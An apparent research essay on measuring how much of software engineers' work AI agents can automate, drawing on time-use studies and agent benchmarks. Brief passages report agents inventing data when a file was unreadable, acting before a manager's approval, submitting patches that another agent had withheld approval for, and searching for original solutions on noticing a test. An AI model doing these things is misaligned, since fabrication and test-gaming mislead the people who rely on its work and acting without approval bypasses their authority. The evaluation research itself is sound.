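Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far the researchers think current AI automates it:

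| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasionally helps, for example with looking something up, without changing how people do the work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, with a person supervising and correcting it |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

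Only level 5 comes close to autonomous completion. An agent at level 4 could save an engineer a great deal of time without adding to the share of the job that AI can do unaided. A benchmark pass rate cannot separate the two levels, because the benchmark provides no supervisor who could correct the agent.

The ratings are the researchers' own opinions, and Epoch AI calls them quite subjective. It calls the list a first attempt that probably omits some tasks and describes others wrongly. It also warns that the list would not capture progress AI systems made in ways unlike human research. Even with a perfect list, measurements of how well AI does each task would be needed. OpenAI has since used the list, which at least suggests that people inside an AI company recognise the work it describes.

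Epoch AI's list cannot replace the one for software developers, because most developers do not train AI models, but the same method would work for them. The single statement about modifying existing software could be split into separate tasks, such as fixing a clearly reported bug, tracking down an intermittent one, closing a security hole, and speeding up a slow program. Such a list would show much more precisely what pull-request benchmarks test. Most of the evidence from SWE-bench Verified would apply to the first task.

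Counting tasks would still be unreliable if the list were more detailed. Suppose a list has ten tasks and AI can do two of them, or 20%. If one of those two is then split into four smaller tasks, AI can do five out of 13, or 38%, although neither the job nor the AI has changed. Weighting tasks by working time solves this, because the hours spent on the original task are divided among the four new ones and the total stays the same. Importance ratings do not solve it, because each of the four new tasks could be as important as the original.

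## How much of developers' time the benchmarked work takes

Published estimates of how much time developers spend coding range from about 11% of the working week to more than half. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers count as coding, and most of the figures are self-reported by developers. The range matters because a benchmark's pass rate applies only to the time developers spend on the kind of work it contains.

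### Two surveys at Microsoft

For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed Microsoft developers in the United States and India in June and July 2024. Of the 6,000 non-managers they invited, 484 (8%) completed the survey. Respondents gave the hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over their last five workdays, and the researchers converted the hours into percentages. Communication and meetings took the largest share, at about 12%, followed by coding new features (11%), debugging (9%), designing systems (6%) and reviewing code (5%).

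Those five figures add up to 43%. The researchers do not say whether they are averages or medians, but they are almost certainly medians. They appear alongside a box plot, which shows the median and spread of the answers. Averages would add up to 100% across all the activities, so the other 11 would need to average 5.2% each (57 ÷ 11). But none of those 11 ranked above code review, which took about 5%, and the researchers name four that took the least time.

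Medians need not add up to 100%. If three developers each spend the whole week on a different activity, the median for each activity is zero, although the average is 33%. The 11% for coding is therefore the share for a developer in the middle of the range, and the average was probably higher. We also cannot add the medians for coding and debugging to conclude that the two together take 20%.

The survey category "coding new features" is also a poor match for SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark. It excludes debugging, refactoring and writing tests, which the survey listed separately, while 87% of the benchmark's tasks are bug fixes. A security campaign at Microsoft during the survey may also have reduced the time developers spent on features.

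For *Today was a Good Day*, Meyer, Barr and colleagues collected 5,971 survey responses from Microsoft developers. According to a summary by DX, a company that studies developers' productivity, the survey ran for four months and asked people about their previous workday, which should be easier to remember than a typical month. On a typical day, coding took 17% of their time, fixing bugs 14% and meetings 15%, according to a comparison in *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021). The comparison treats these figures as averages, so coding and bug fixing together took 31%.

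In *The Daily Life of Software Developers*, Wilson (2021) was not surprised that the respondents spent so little time on development. But the average combines very different kinds of days. DX says the researchers identified six, including coding, bug-fixing and meeting days. Developers spent about half an hour more reading and writing code on days they considered good than on bad ones.

The share for coding does not seem peculiar to Microsoft. In the 2021 comparison, people at many companies who worked from home during the pandemic put coding at 18% to 20%. They reported smaller shares than the Microsoft developers for bug fixing (10% to 11%) and meetings (8% to 10%). But *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) points out that percentages can hide a change in hours. People who worked longer days at home could have spent as many hours in meetings as the Microsoft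 developers while reporting a smaller share.

### Where the 16% figure comes from

The market research firm IDC asked what percentage of a typical month developers spent on each of eight activities (CodeCraftGuru, *Developers spend most of their time not coding*). The answer for application development was 16% in 2024, a widely repeated figure, up from 15% a year earlier. *Developers spend only 16% of their working time on coding* (Danshyna, 2025) lists the other seven: writing requirements and tests (14%), security (13%), user experience (10%), and four kinds of work on releasing and monitoring software (11% or 12% each).

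The eight answers add up to 100%, with no entry for meetings, email or planning, so respondents must have either left that time out or counted it in the other categories. If they left it out, and it took a quarter of their time, application development would take 12% of the whole month rather than 16%. But the application development category excludes tests and security repairs, which also involve changing code.

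The answers are also suspiciously even, all within four percentage points of the 12.5% that eight equal shares would give. Some respondents may not have known how they had spent their time and so spread it across the list. If so, a list with fewer options would have produced a higher figure for coding.

Atlassian, which makes project management software, also says that developers spend 16% of their time coding, but its report *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) credits the number to IDC's report of February 2025, so it is not a second measurement. A later Atlassian blog post (2025) about the company's own survey of 3,500 developers and managers gives the 16% without naming a source, and SiliconANGLE's *Devs are spending only 16% of their time coding* (2026) attributes it to the company's "own findings". Atlassian's report also describes the remaining 84% as time outside the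 code editor, which cannot be right, because developers write tests and fix security holes in the editor.

Other companies' figures need similar care, because a company that sells a product to reduce some kind of work has a reason to define that work broadly. *Amazon says developers spend 'just one hour per day' on actual coding* (Lake, 2024) reports a claim from a post by Amazon's cloud business. Danshyna notes that Amazon gave no evidence for the claim and was advertising its own AI agent at the time. ITPro's *Developers spend 17 hours a week on security* describes a survey by Checkmarx, a security company. Seventeen hours is more than 40% of a 40-hour week, about three times the share in IDC's survey.

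### Computer logs and meeting hours

In *The Work Life of Developers*, Meyer, Barton and colleagues used a program to record which window was active every ten seconds on the computers of 20 developers at four companies, over a total of 220 workdays. Coding, which included reading and navigating code as well as editing it, took 21.0% of the time. Email took 14.5%, work-related web browsing 11.4%, planned meetings 6.5%, informal conversations 3.4% and code review 1.3%.

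A log records which program a developer is using but not why. If someone looks up a function's documentation while fixing a bug, the time is logged as browsing, although an engineer would call it part of the fix. Developers spent another 12.0% of their time controlling other computers remotely, and the researchers could not tell what the developers were doing there. If we add all of this time to coding, along with the small amounts spent in debuggers and version control (the software that stores a project's history), the total is 45.5%. Coding could therefore have taken anywhere from about a fifth to almost half of the developers' time.

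Logs are least reliable for time spent away from the keyboard. Developers averaged 8.4 hours between their first and last input of the day, but actively used the mouse or keyboard for only 4.3 of them. The program asked participants every hour what they had been doing, and the researchers used the answers to identify meetings and breaks. They left unexplained idle time out of the total, so an unreported meeting, or half an hour spent thinking about a design, was not counted.

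The highest estimate comes from a study of meetings, *Understanding Coordination in Global Software Engineering* (Stray and Moe, 2020), which surveyed employees of a large engineering-software company in 2017. The developers reported 5.4 hours of programming, 1.6 hours of testing and 2.4 hours of meetings a day. More than half of the meeting time was unscheduled, and logs tend to miss such conversations.

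Those hours add up to 9.4 a day before any email or documentation, and programming accounts for 57% of them. The developers may have overestimated, or counted some time twice, for example when they discussed code with a colleague while writing it. If they worked eight hours a day, and their figures for meetings and testing were right, programming took at most half the day.

### Why the estimates differ

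Two surveys fall in the middle of the range. Sonar's *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?* puts writing and improving code at 32% of the week, and maintenance, testing and security problems at another 35%. DevX reports a survey by Electric Cloud, a software vendor, in which engineers spent 19.1 hours a week on coding tasks and 22.4 hours on everything else, so coding took 46% of their working time.

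| Source | Method | What counts as coding | Share of time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Survey of 484 Microsoft developers | New features only | About 11%, probably a median | Low response rate |
| IDC, as reported by Danshyna | Survey | Application development | 16% | No category for meetings |
| Meyer and colleagues' survey | 5,971 responses at Microsoft | Coding, without bug fixing | 17% (31% with bug fixing) | One company, and self-reported |
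| Meyer and colleagues' logs | 20 developers at four companies | Reading, editing and navigating code | 21% | Small sample, and work away from the computer is often missing |
| Sonar | Survey | Writing or improving code | 32% | Self-reported |
| Electric Cloud, as reported by DevX | Survey | "Coding tasks" | 46% | Vendor's survey with a loose definition |
| Stray and Moe | Survey at one company | Programming | 57% | Hours add up to an implausibly long day |

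Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. Including bug fixes nearly doubles the share of time in Meyer and colleagues' survey, from 17% to 31%. In Sonar's figures, counting all work on code, including maintenance and testing, would raise the share from 32% to 67%.

The definition of benchmarked work should match what a benchmark agent does, which is to read unfamiliar code, find the lines responsible and change them. A definition limited to typing would therefore be much too narrow. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier log study in which programmers spent 70% of their time in the editor understanding code. Including code review or design meetings would make the definition too broad. Coding plus bug fixing, at 31%, is probably the closest match in these studies, although it includes bugs that nobody has described clearly and features that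 nobody has fully specified.

Seniority also affects how much time people spend coding, so a sample with many senior people will show less of it. In Electric Cloud's survey, technical architects, who are usually senior, wrote code for about 14 hours a week, five fewer than software engineers. At the company that Stray and Moe studied, architects spent 4.9 hours a day in meetings, twice as long as developers.

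How developers spend their time also depends on their employer. Sonar found that maintenance took 19% of developers' time overall but 32% in organisations with more than 500 developers. In the log study, two developers from one company spent less than a minute a day on email, while the other participants averaged 74 minutes. Duties also vary. In a Stack Overflow (2025) survey of more than 800 developers, about 45% reported designing architecture, 43% keeping systems reliable and 23% managing or hiring people.

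Estimates of how developers spend their time may depend on whether developers report it themselves or a program records it. For coding, Meyer and colleagues' survey and logs give similar shares, 17% and 21%. For meetings, the survey gives 15%, and the logs give about 10% even with informal conversations included. But the two studies covered different people and used different categories, so comparing them doesn't show how much the method matters. To find out, researchers would need to log and survey the same developers in the same week.

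### What has changed since AI assistants arrived

Many of these figures come from before AI tools were in daily use. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers who used such tools, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first round had 158 participants and the second had 101, with 95 people in both. Participants rated how using an assistant changed the time they spent on each of six activities, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more).

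In the second round, 82% reported spending less time writing code, and only 2% reported spending more. Reviewing code was the only activity with an average above the neutral score of 3, and its average was just 3.15. Among people who answered both times, no single activity changed significantly over the six months, but the balance shifted significantly from designing, writing and refactoring towards reviewing, testing and debugging.

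These ratings do not measure how many hours moved. "Much less" time could mean half an hour a week for one engineer and ten hours for another, so we cannot use the results to update the 31%. The sample is also unusual, since the researchers recruited largely through their own networks and about two in five participants lived in New Zealand.

Most participants felt that they spent less time on the six activities overall. To describe what filled that time, Vella and Blincoe propose a new category, supervisory engineering work, which means directing an AI tool, judging its output and correcting its mistakes. One participant described the job as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way". Participants may not think of reading an AI tool's code as code review, which usually means reading a colleague's pull request, so the survey may have understated how much checking they did.

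Records of developers' activity suggest that AI's effect on how they spend their time depends on their experience. Vella and Blincoe cite a study of open-source projects by Xu and colleagues, which found that core developers reviewed 6.5% more code after the AI assistant GitHub Copilot arrived but wrote 19% less original code. Another study they cite found that access to Copilot shifted developers' effort from project management to coding, especially among less experienced developers. The two findings are compatible if newcomers write more code with AI and experienced developers have to check it.

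Developers may not notice how their work is changing. Sergeyuk and colleagues compared two years of editor logs from 400 developers who used AI with logs from 400 who did not. The AI users wrote much more code but deleted much more too, and they switched more often between the editor and other programs. Yet most of the 62 other AI users the researchers surveyed, all professionals, perceived little change apart from higher productivity. This is a reason to treat self-reported time with caution, including the ratings that Vella and Blincoe collected.

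In Atlassian's 2025 survey, 68% of developers said that AI saved them more than ten hours a week. If they spent only 16% of a 40-hour week coding, or 6.4 hours, most of them would have had to save a lot of time on other work. Atlassian believes that they did, and reports that they used AI for searching, testing and documentation. Respondents may instead have overestimated their savings. They said they spent the saved time mainly on improving code and building new features, so even a real saving might not reduce the share of the week spent on code.

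AI tools have also become far more capable since Vella and Blincoe's second questionnaire, as METR's time horizons show. Engineers who now give agents whole tasks probably write less code and supervise more than the participants did.

### Turning a pass rate into a share of the week

With a time share, we can complete the part of the earlier sum that concerns writing code. Let *t* be the share of the week that goes to the benchmarked kind of work when people do it without AI. Let *p* be the pass rate, and *m* the share of passing patches that a maintainer would accept. The share of the week's work that an agent could complete unaided through writing code is

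*t* × *p* × *m*

The table below is an illustration, not an estimate of what agents can do. It assumes a 40-hour week and a pass rate of 80%, which is close to the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. In Meyer and colleagues' survey, coding takes 17% of developers' time (the narrow definition), and coding and bug fixing together take 31% (the broad definition). The discounted figures set *m* to 58%, the adjusted share of passing patches that maintainers accepted in METR's study.

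| Definition of coding | Time spent on it | Agent's share if every passing patch is acceptable | Agent's share if 58% are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 6.8 hours | 5.4 hours (14% of the week) | 3.2 hours (8%) |
| Broad | 12.4 hours | 9.9 hours (25%) | 5.8 hours (14%) |

An 80% pass rate therefore becomes between 8% and 25% of the week, counting only the writing of code.

To see which input matters most, we can start from the broad, discounted result of 14% and change one number at a time:

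| Input | Low value | High value | Agent's share of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time share (*t*) | 11% | 57% | 5% to 26% |
| Acceptable share of passing patches (*m*) | 40% | 100% | 10% to 25% |
| Pass rate (*p*) | 62% | 97% | 11% to 17% |

The time shares are the lowest and highest in the studies above. The low value of *m* comes from METR's unadjusted figures, and the high value means no discount. The low pass rate, 62%, is the top agent's score on SWE-bench Verified after Yu and colleagues added stricter tests, and the high one, 97%, is the best score on the original tests by September 2026.

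The time share affects the answer most, changing it by a factor of about five, compared with 2.5 for the acceptance rate and 1.6 for the pass rate. The factor is that large partly because the range includes two doubtful extremes. Choosing between just the narrow and broad definitions in the first table changes the answer by a factor of 1.8, about as much as applying the 58% discount. Even so, deciding whether bug fixing counts as coding changes the answer more than going from the stricter score of 62% to the record of 97%.

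The calculation also assumes that the 80% of tasks an agent passed account for 80% of the hours. If they accounted for only 60%, the 14% would fall to 11%.

A more serious mistake would be to take *t* from engineers who already use agents heavily. Suppose a team once spent 31% of its time on coding and bug fixing, and now spends 10% because agents write most of the code. Multiplying 10% by a pass rate of 80% would suggest that AI could do 8% of the job, although the team has already handed over most of its coding. As agents improve, the 10% would shrink further, and AI would appear less capable. Newer time-use studies can show what engineers still do, but *t* has to come from people working without AI.

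## How agents do on specification, coordination and maintenance

Pull-request benchmarks measure how often agents complete only one part of an engineer's job, writing code changes. Researchers have since built tests of specification (finding out and deciding what software should do), coordination (working with other people) and maintenance. Agents usually score lower on these tests than on pull-request benchmarks, but how much lower depends heavily on how each test works.

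### Short and incomplete requests

*Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can work from the kind of message an engineer might get from a colleague. It has 100 tasks, half of them private, from 12 open-source projects. Snorkel AI, a data company, and its partners at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison took the tasks from pull requests that experienced contributors had written since February 2026, sometimes combining several into one larger task. According to Snorkel AI, the median instruction is 31% as long as in SWE-Bench Pro.

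In one task, the agent has to find the cause of a bug in Electric, a service that keeps other programs supplied with the latest data from a database. According to the 549-character bug report, a backlog in the database keeps growing until somebody restarts the service, although everything else seems to work. The report also identifies the value that stops advancing and the kind of transaction that triggers the problem, so its writer had already done some of the diagnosis. A less expert user might have reported only that the database was running out of disk space.

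In another task, the agent has to add support for multi-step evaluations to Harbor, a program for running AI evaluations. The engineer who built this feature had to decide how to combine the scores from different steps, and chose to put the steps in a folder called `steps`. Harbor's maintainer noticed in review that each step also needed a check that its setup had worked. The agent gets a general description of the feature and has to make most of these choices itself.

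Ordinary hidden tests would be unfair here, because whoever wrote them would have to assume a name for the folder. Snorkel AI therefore uses a validation agent, a second AI agent that reads the finished patch and writes tests to fit it. The agent follows an expert's instructions, which for Harbor include checking that the steps run in order. An AI judge reviews the tests, which then run like any others. Snorkel AI also checks that the process consistently passes the original engineer's solution and fails an empty patch.

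The basic solve rate is the share of attempts that work correctly. The tasteful solve rate counts only correct attempts that also meet the task's rubric, avoid needless code, follow the project's conventions and compare acceptably with the expert's solution. Two AI models judge the code's quality, and the threshold is low, since any score above 2 out of 5 passes.

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Snorkel AI's published table, with a basic rate of 61.8% and a tasteful rate of 39.3%. GPT-6 Astra had 60% and 36.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 57.9% and 34.7%. Differences of two or three points mean little on a test of this size. For all three models, about six in ten working solutions were also tasteful. This share is close to METR's adjusted figure for the share of passing patches that maintainers would accept, though the tasks and graders differed.

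No leading agent produced a tasteful solution to the Harbor task. In July, about half of the tasks had no tasteful solution from any agent. Snorkel AI also wrote a version of each task with extra hints, and agents solved all but about five. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from missing knowledge and judgment, although a hint about where to look for a bug also saves the agent some investigation.

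Different models succeed on different tasks. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) compares three models that each solved 33 tasks tastefully. The three had only 13 of those tasks in common, and together they solved 55. A company could therefore solve more tasks with three models than with one, but somebody would have to recognise which patch was good.

### Asking the client

Engineers can ask questions when a request is incomplete. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let agents do the same on 100 tasks based on jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each client had paid at least $4,000 for new software.

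The agent begins with an incomplete request and questions a simulated client, an AI model that has the full requirements. Another model checks every reply for accuracy. The agent chooses when to stop asking questions, then builds the software without further help. The attempt succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63%, and the weakest of the nine models on 39%.

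The researchers also gave two of the weaker models different amounts of information about the same tasks:

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| The request and a chance to ask questions | 49% | 39% |
| The full requirements | 75% | 71% |

These results support Brooks's view that much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to build. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 26 percentage points because its questions did not uncover or settle every requirement, and another 25 because it could not build the software even from full requirements. But by asking questions, Luna recovered 62% of what it had lost through the incomplete request, so agents can already do a good deal of the work of deciding what to build.

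The simulated client has a complete and fixed list of requirements, unlike the clients Brooks described. The agents were also instructed to ask about critical details, so the test does not show whether they would have noticed the gaps on their own. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up after the first quarter of the exchange. Some clients may have thought of them only after seeing a version of the software.

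Agents sometimes knew a requirement but failed to meet it. Li and colleagues questioned a separate copy of each agent about what the client wanted. For 6% to 8% of all requirements, depending on the model, the agent explained the requirement correctly but failed to implement it.

### Working with colleagues

TheAgentCompany (2024) was an early attempt to test agents inside an organisation. It simulates a small software company with its own chat service, file storage, project planner and code repository. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) explains that AI models play the employees and that agents earn partial credit for reaching checkpoints. To finish a task, an agent might have to find the right colleague and ask for information. In Xu and colleagues' original experiments, the best agent fully completed 24% of the tasks.

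*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same environment to compare agents with 48 freelancers on 16 tasks, not all of them in software. The agents were at least 88% faster and 90% cheaper, but their work was worse. When some agents could not read a file, they invented data to produce a plausible result. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so these faults may be less common now.

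*SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino and colleagues, 2025) tested models on management tasks as well as coding. The coding tasks come from paid freelance work on the software of Expensify, an expenses company. In the management tasks, the model chooses among several freelancers' proposals for solving a problem, and it succeeds if it picks the one the real manager chose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original experiments, succeeded on 44.9% of the public management tasks and 26.2% of the public coding tasks. These scores don't show that it was a better manager than programmer, because a model can sometimes pick the right proposal by luck. Guessing among four proposals, for example, would be right a quarter of the time. Choosing a proposal is also only a small part of managing people, who may disagree with the decision or fail to carry it out.

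Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) test current models much more broadly in *CoworkerBench*, which gives agents a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations. They argue that the simulated colleagues in earlier tests, including TheAgentCompany, mostly supply information. Those in *CoworkerBench* have goals and authority, and can refuse requests or press the agent to do something it should not. The tasks are easy, such as updating a schedule.

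In one task, the agent manages a television station's schedule after a network broadcast displaces a local programme. An advertiser loses its slot, and the agent may offer a replacement only after the sales manager agrees. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent, handled this correctly in one attempt out of three. In the other two, it offered the replacement before the manager had agreed, and in one of those it then tried to withdraw the offer.

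The same agent solved an average of 68.2% of the 100 tasks per attempt, and solved 50% of them on all three attempts. Across the models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks that required only technical work, 69.7% of those that depended on relationships with other people, and 61.3% of those that required discretion or fairness.

Those low percentages do not mean that people would have done better. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same workdays, and the average agent beat them on everything except discretion, where it did no better. However, the professionals were newcomers to an invented organisation, so they lacked the knowledge of colleagues that makes experienced employees good at this.

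*CoworkerBench* also gives some evidence on whether a model's general ability predicts how well it does work that benchmarks rarely cover. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index correlated at 0.87 with the pass rate on most of the checks, but at only 0.30 with the pass rate on keeping confidences. More reasoning reduced failures to do something necessary by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. The correlations are rough because they come from 11 models, and most of the tasks are not in software, but the results suggest that discretion may not improve along with coding.

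*SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026), the most direct test of coordination in software, divides each pull-request task among several agents. It turns 246 SWE-bench issues into 250 team tasks. One agent writes the patch, another reviews it, a third approves changes to particular files, and a fourth runs the tests and submits the result. Some teams also have an agent responsible for security, quality or releases. Each agent has notes that the others cannot see.

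Teams of GPT-6.1 Sol agents completed the required steps in 78.4% of the tasks, but only 35.2% of their patches passed the SWE-bench tests. The agents worked on shortened copies of the code with an extra comment at the top of each file. Many patches failed because they included lines from that comment, so the pass rate is not a fair measure of teamwork.

A fault in the setup prevented the agents responsible for security, quality and releases from opening some of the records they needed. Claude Opus 5.5 withheld approval in 120 of 150 such cases, and in 114 of those the team waited until it ran out of turns. GPT-6.1 Sol withheld approval in 52, and in 49 of those another agent submitted the patch anyway. A human team would probably have reported the fault to someone who could fix it, but the agents had no one outside the team to tell.

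### Changing the same code again and again

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has agents build on their own earlier changes instead of giving them a fresh copy of the code each time. Each of the 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real project and aims for a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits later.

In each of up to 20 rounds, the same model acts first as architect and then as programmer. The architect examines which of the later version's tests still fail and writes up to five requirements, and the programmer changes the code to meet them. The next round starts from the resulting code.

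Each round gets a score between −1 and 1. If the code passes more tests than it did at the start, the score is the number gained divided by the number it needed to gain to match the target. If it passes fewer, the score is negative, and its size is the number lost divided by the number passed at the start. For example, if the code passes 80 tests at the start and the target passes 100, then passing 90 scores 10/20, or 0.5, and passing 60 scores −20/80, or −0.25.

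The final measure, called EvoScore, is a weighted average of the scores *r* from *n* rounds:

EvoScore = (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ) ÷ (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)

When γ is 1, every round counts equally, and when it is larger, later rounds count more. Suppose one agent scores 0.8 and then 0.4, while another scores 0.4 and then 0.8. Both average 0.6 if γ is 1. If γ is 2, the agent that declined gets 0.53 and the one that improved gets 0.67. The idea is that poorly designed code becomes harder to change, which lowers scores in later rounds.

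In March 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, with the largest gains among models released that year. But most of the 18 models broke working code in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half. Human developers also break working code, but we have no figure for how often they did so on the same projects, so we cannot tell how far behind the agents were.

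A later test of newer models suggests that the errors agents leave behind are a bigger problem than the things they break. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 73 features to build, each in two to ten stages. The researchers recovered the stages from the projects' histories and gave them to the agents one at a time. In one example, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then one that starts a job and waits for it to finish, and then support for files. The agent never learns whether its work on an earlier stage passed the hidden tests.

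Claude Opus 5.5 passed the first stage of 83.6% of the features, but only 49.3% of its finished features passed the final tests. Much of that drop is expected because features have 3.6 stages on average. An agent with an independent 83.6% chance of passing each stage would complete about 52% of features of that length. So the result does not prove that Opus 5.5 got worse as it went along.

Errors carried over from one stage to the next. Across all ten agents, a stage's new functions worked in 70.2% of cases when the previous stage had succeeded and in 22.6% when it had failed. Part of this difference would arise because some features are harder than others, but the researchers found inherited defects in 72.9% of the later stages that failed. After a failure, the agents overlooked the earlier error about 95% of the time. A report from a colleague or user might have changed the outcome, but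 the test excludes such reports to measure unaided work.

Agents seldom broke earlier functions. Only 3.3% of the features whose new functions worked broke an older function. *EvoWeb* (2026), a similar test with web applications, found that 94.8% of the tests an agent had passed earlier still passed after later requests. These results are compatible with the frequent breakages in SWE-CI, which has many more rounds. An agent with a 5% chance of breaking something in each round would get through 20 rounds without breaking anything only 36% of the time.

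### Refactoring, updating tests and diagnosing outages

*CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) grades agents on refactoring, which SWE-bench leaves out almost entirely. It uses 100 large refactorings by human developers, which changed an average of 92 files each. An AI model wrote rules that recognise the old code patterns and the new ones that replaced them. An agent's score depends on how many of the patterns it converts, and it gets credit only if the project's existing tests still pass.

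The best agent scored 69.6% when given a detailed description of the refactoring. No agent reached 8% when the instructions, which averaged 38 characters, named only a general area to improve. Agents often made small changes where the developers had reorganised a large part of the program. But the low scores also reflect the grading, because an agent would get little credit for a different but equally sensible refactoring. The experiment therefore shows that agents seldom choose the same refactoring as the developers, but it is weaker evidence that they choose badly.

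Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes refactoring tasks that involve changing about twice as many lines as tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. It grades the results with tests and a list of criteria for readable, well-organised code. The best score at launch was 48.57, by Claude Opus 4.7. The paper reports that agents managed simple refactorings but struggled with changes in many places across a project.

Engineers also have to update a project's tests when its code changes. On *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), an updated test succeeds if it passes on the new code and fails on the old. The best agents succeeded in about 75% of cases. The agent can see the code change, so the task is more clearly defined than most refactoring, which may explain the higher scores.

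*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes ITBench-AA, a benchmark for operations work that IBM and the testing company Artificial Analysis built. It contains 59 incidents based on real events. The agent receives the alerts, error records and measurements that an engineer would examine, and must identify what went wrong. In one incident, seven alerts reported high error rates because somebody had taken servers offline for maintenance. An agent gets no credit for an incident if it misses any of the causes.

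Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 46.7%, and GPT-5.5 had 45.8%. The test covers only diagnosis. During a real outage, engineers also have to decide whether a risky repair is worth trying, restore the service and tell users what is happening. They also have less time and may not have all the evidence yet.

### The same models on both kinds of test

Digital Applied (2026) quotes a public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified scores that includes three models Snorkel AI also tested. The table also includes Claude Opus 5, which Dan and colleagues tested on their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro.

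| Model | Pull-request benchmark | Senior SWE-Bench, basic | Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% (SWE-bench Verified) | 46.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% (SWE-bench Verified) | 44.2% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% (SWE-bench Verified) | 53.7% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% (repaired SWE-Bench Pro) | 62.1% | 34.7% |

The gap between SWE-bench Verified scores and the tasteful rate fell from about 70 percentage points for Opus 4.7 to 60 for Fable 5, while the gap with the basic rate stayed at about 41. On these figures, newer models have improved more at writing code that fits a project than at making underspecified changes work. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have since raised the basic rate to about 62%, so the gap with the basic rate may be narrowing too.

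Differences in instructions may not fully explain the gap between scores on SWE-bench Verified and Senior SWE-Bench. Senior SWE-Bench tasks are larger, so a model could do worse on them even with perfect instructions. Models may also have memorised some of the older fixes in SWE-bench Verified. Scores close to 100% on that test cannot rise much further, so any progress on Senior SWE-Bench narrows the gap.

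Comparisons within a single test are more informative, because researchers can change one part of the work while keeping the programming much the same. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate on SWE-Clar fell from 75% to 49% when it had to get the requirements from a client. The best score on CodeTaste fell from about 70% to under 8% when the agent had to choose the refactoring. On FeatureArc, Opus 5.5 scored 84% on first stages and 49% on whole features. In each case, agents did much better when the task was as clearly defined and self-contained as in a pull-request benchmark.

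Newer models seem to be improving at specification and maintenance as well as coding, though from a lower level. The tasteful rate more than doubled from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5, and SWE-CI found steady gains within each company's models. Among the nine models in SWE-Clar, those that understood the client better also built more working software, with a correlation of 0.89. The evidence of improvement is weakest for coordination, where *CoworkerBench* suggests that discretion depends little on general ability.

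Models that score about the same on one kind of work can still score very differently on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored just under 75% at updating tests, but on Senior SWE-Bench, Gemini's basic solve rate was 9.5% and Claude's was 46.8%. The two models used different tools to update tests and the same tools on Senior SWE-Bench, which may explain part of the difference.

### What is still artificial

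Like pull-request benchmarks, several of these tests draw their tasks from changes that a project accepted. Harbor's maintainer, for example, had already agreed that evaluations with several steps were worth supporting. SWE-Clar starts from clients' commissions instead, but it leaves out design work that could not be graded objectively.

The histories are short compared with the life of most software. Naur's compiler lost its structure over about ten years, whereas the average SWE-CI task covers less than eight months. Each SWE-CI task also has a fixed target version of the code, and the architect can see which of that version's tests the current code fails. Real maintainers do not have tests from a future version of their code, and their users may change their minds during the work.

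AI models also do much of the grading, and they need a lot of help to do it well. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to judge *CoworkerBench* attempts without the prepared list of checks, four of them missed more than half of the failures. Senior SWE-Bench gives its graders an expert's solution for comparison, but adding a second AI judge still lowered scores by about 4% on average.

Agents increasingly notice that they are taking a test. Ehrenberg reported in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) that Fable 5 showed signs of noticing in 49% of attempts, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8. Agents that noticed often searched for the original solution. Snorkel AI responded by restricting internet access and excluding tasks on which a leading model had succeeded by cheating. Even an agent that does not cheat might behave differently when it expects hidden tests,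 for example by guessing which names the tests will require.

Some of these features make the tests harder than real work. Agents in FeatureArc get no bug reports, and those in SWE-Clar cannot show the client a first version. Researchers have also favoured difficult tasks. Barres and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of four strong models had failed it, and Thillen and colleagues looked for especially large refactorings. An agent that scores 50% on such a test could do much better on ordinary work of the same kind, so we cannot simply use these scores as the missing completion rates for an engineer's job.

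## How benchmark scores compare with results at work

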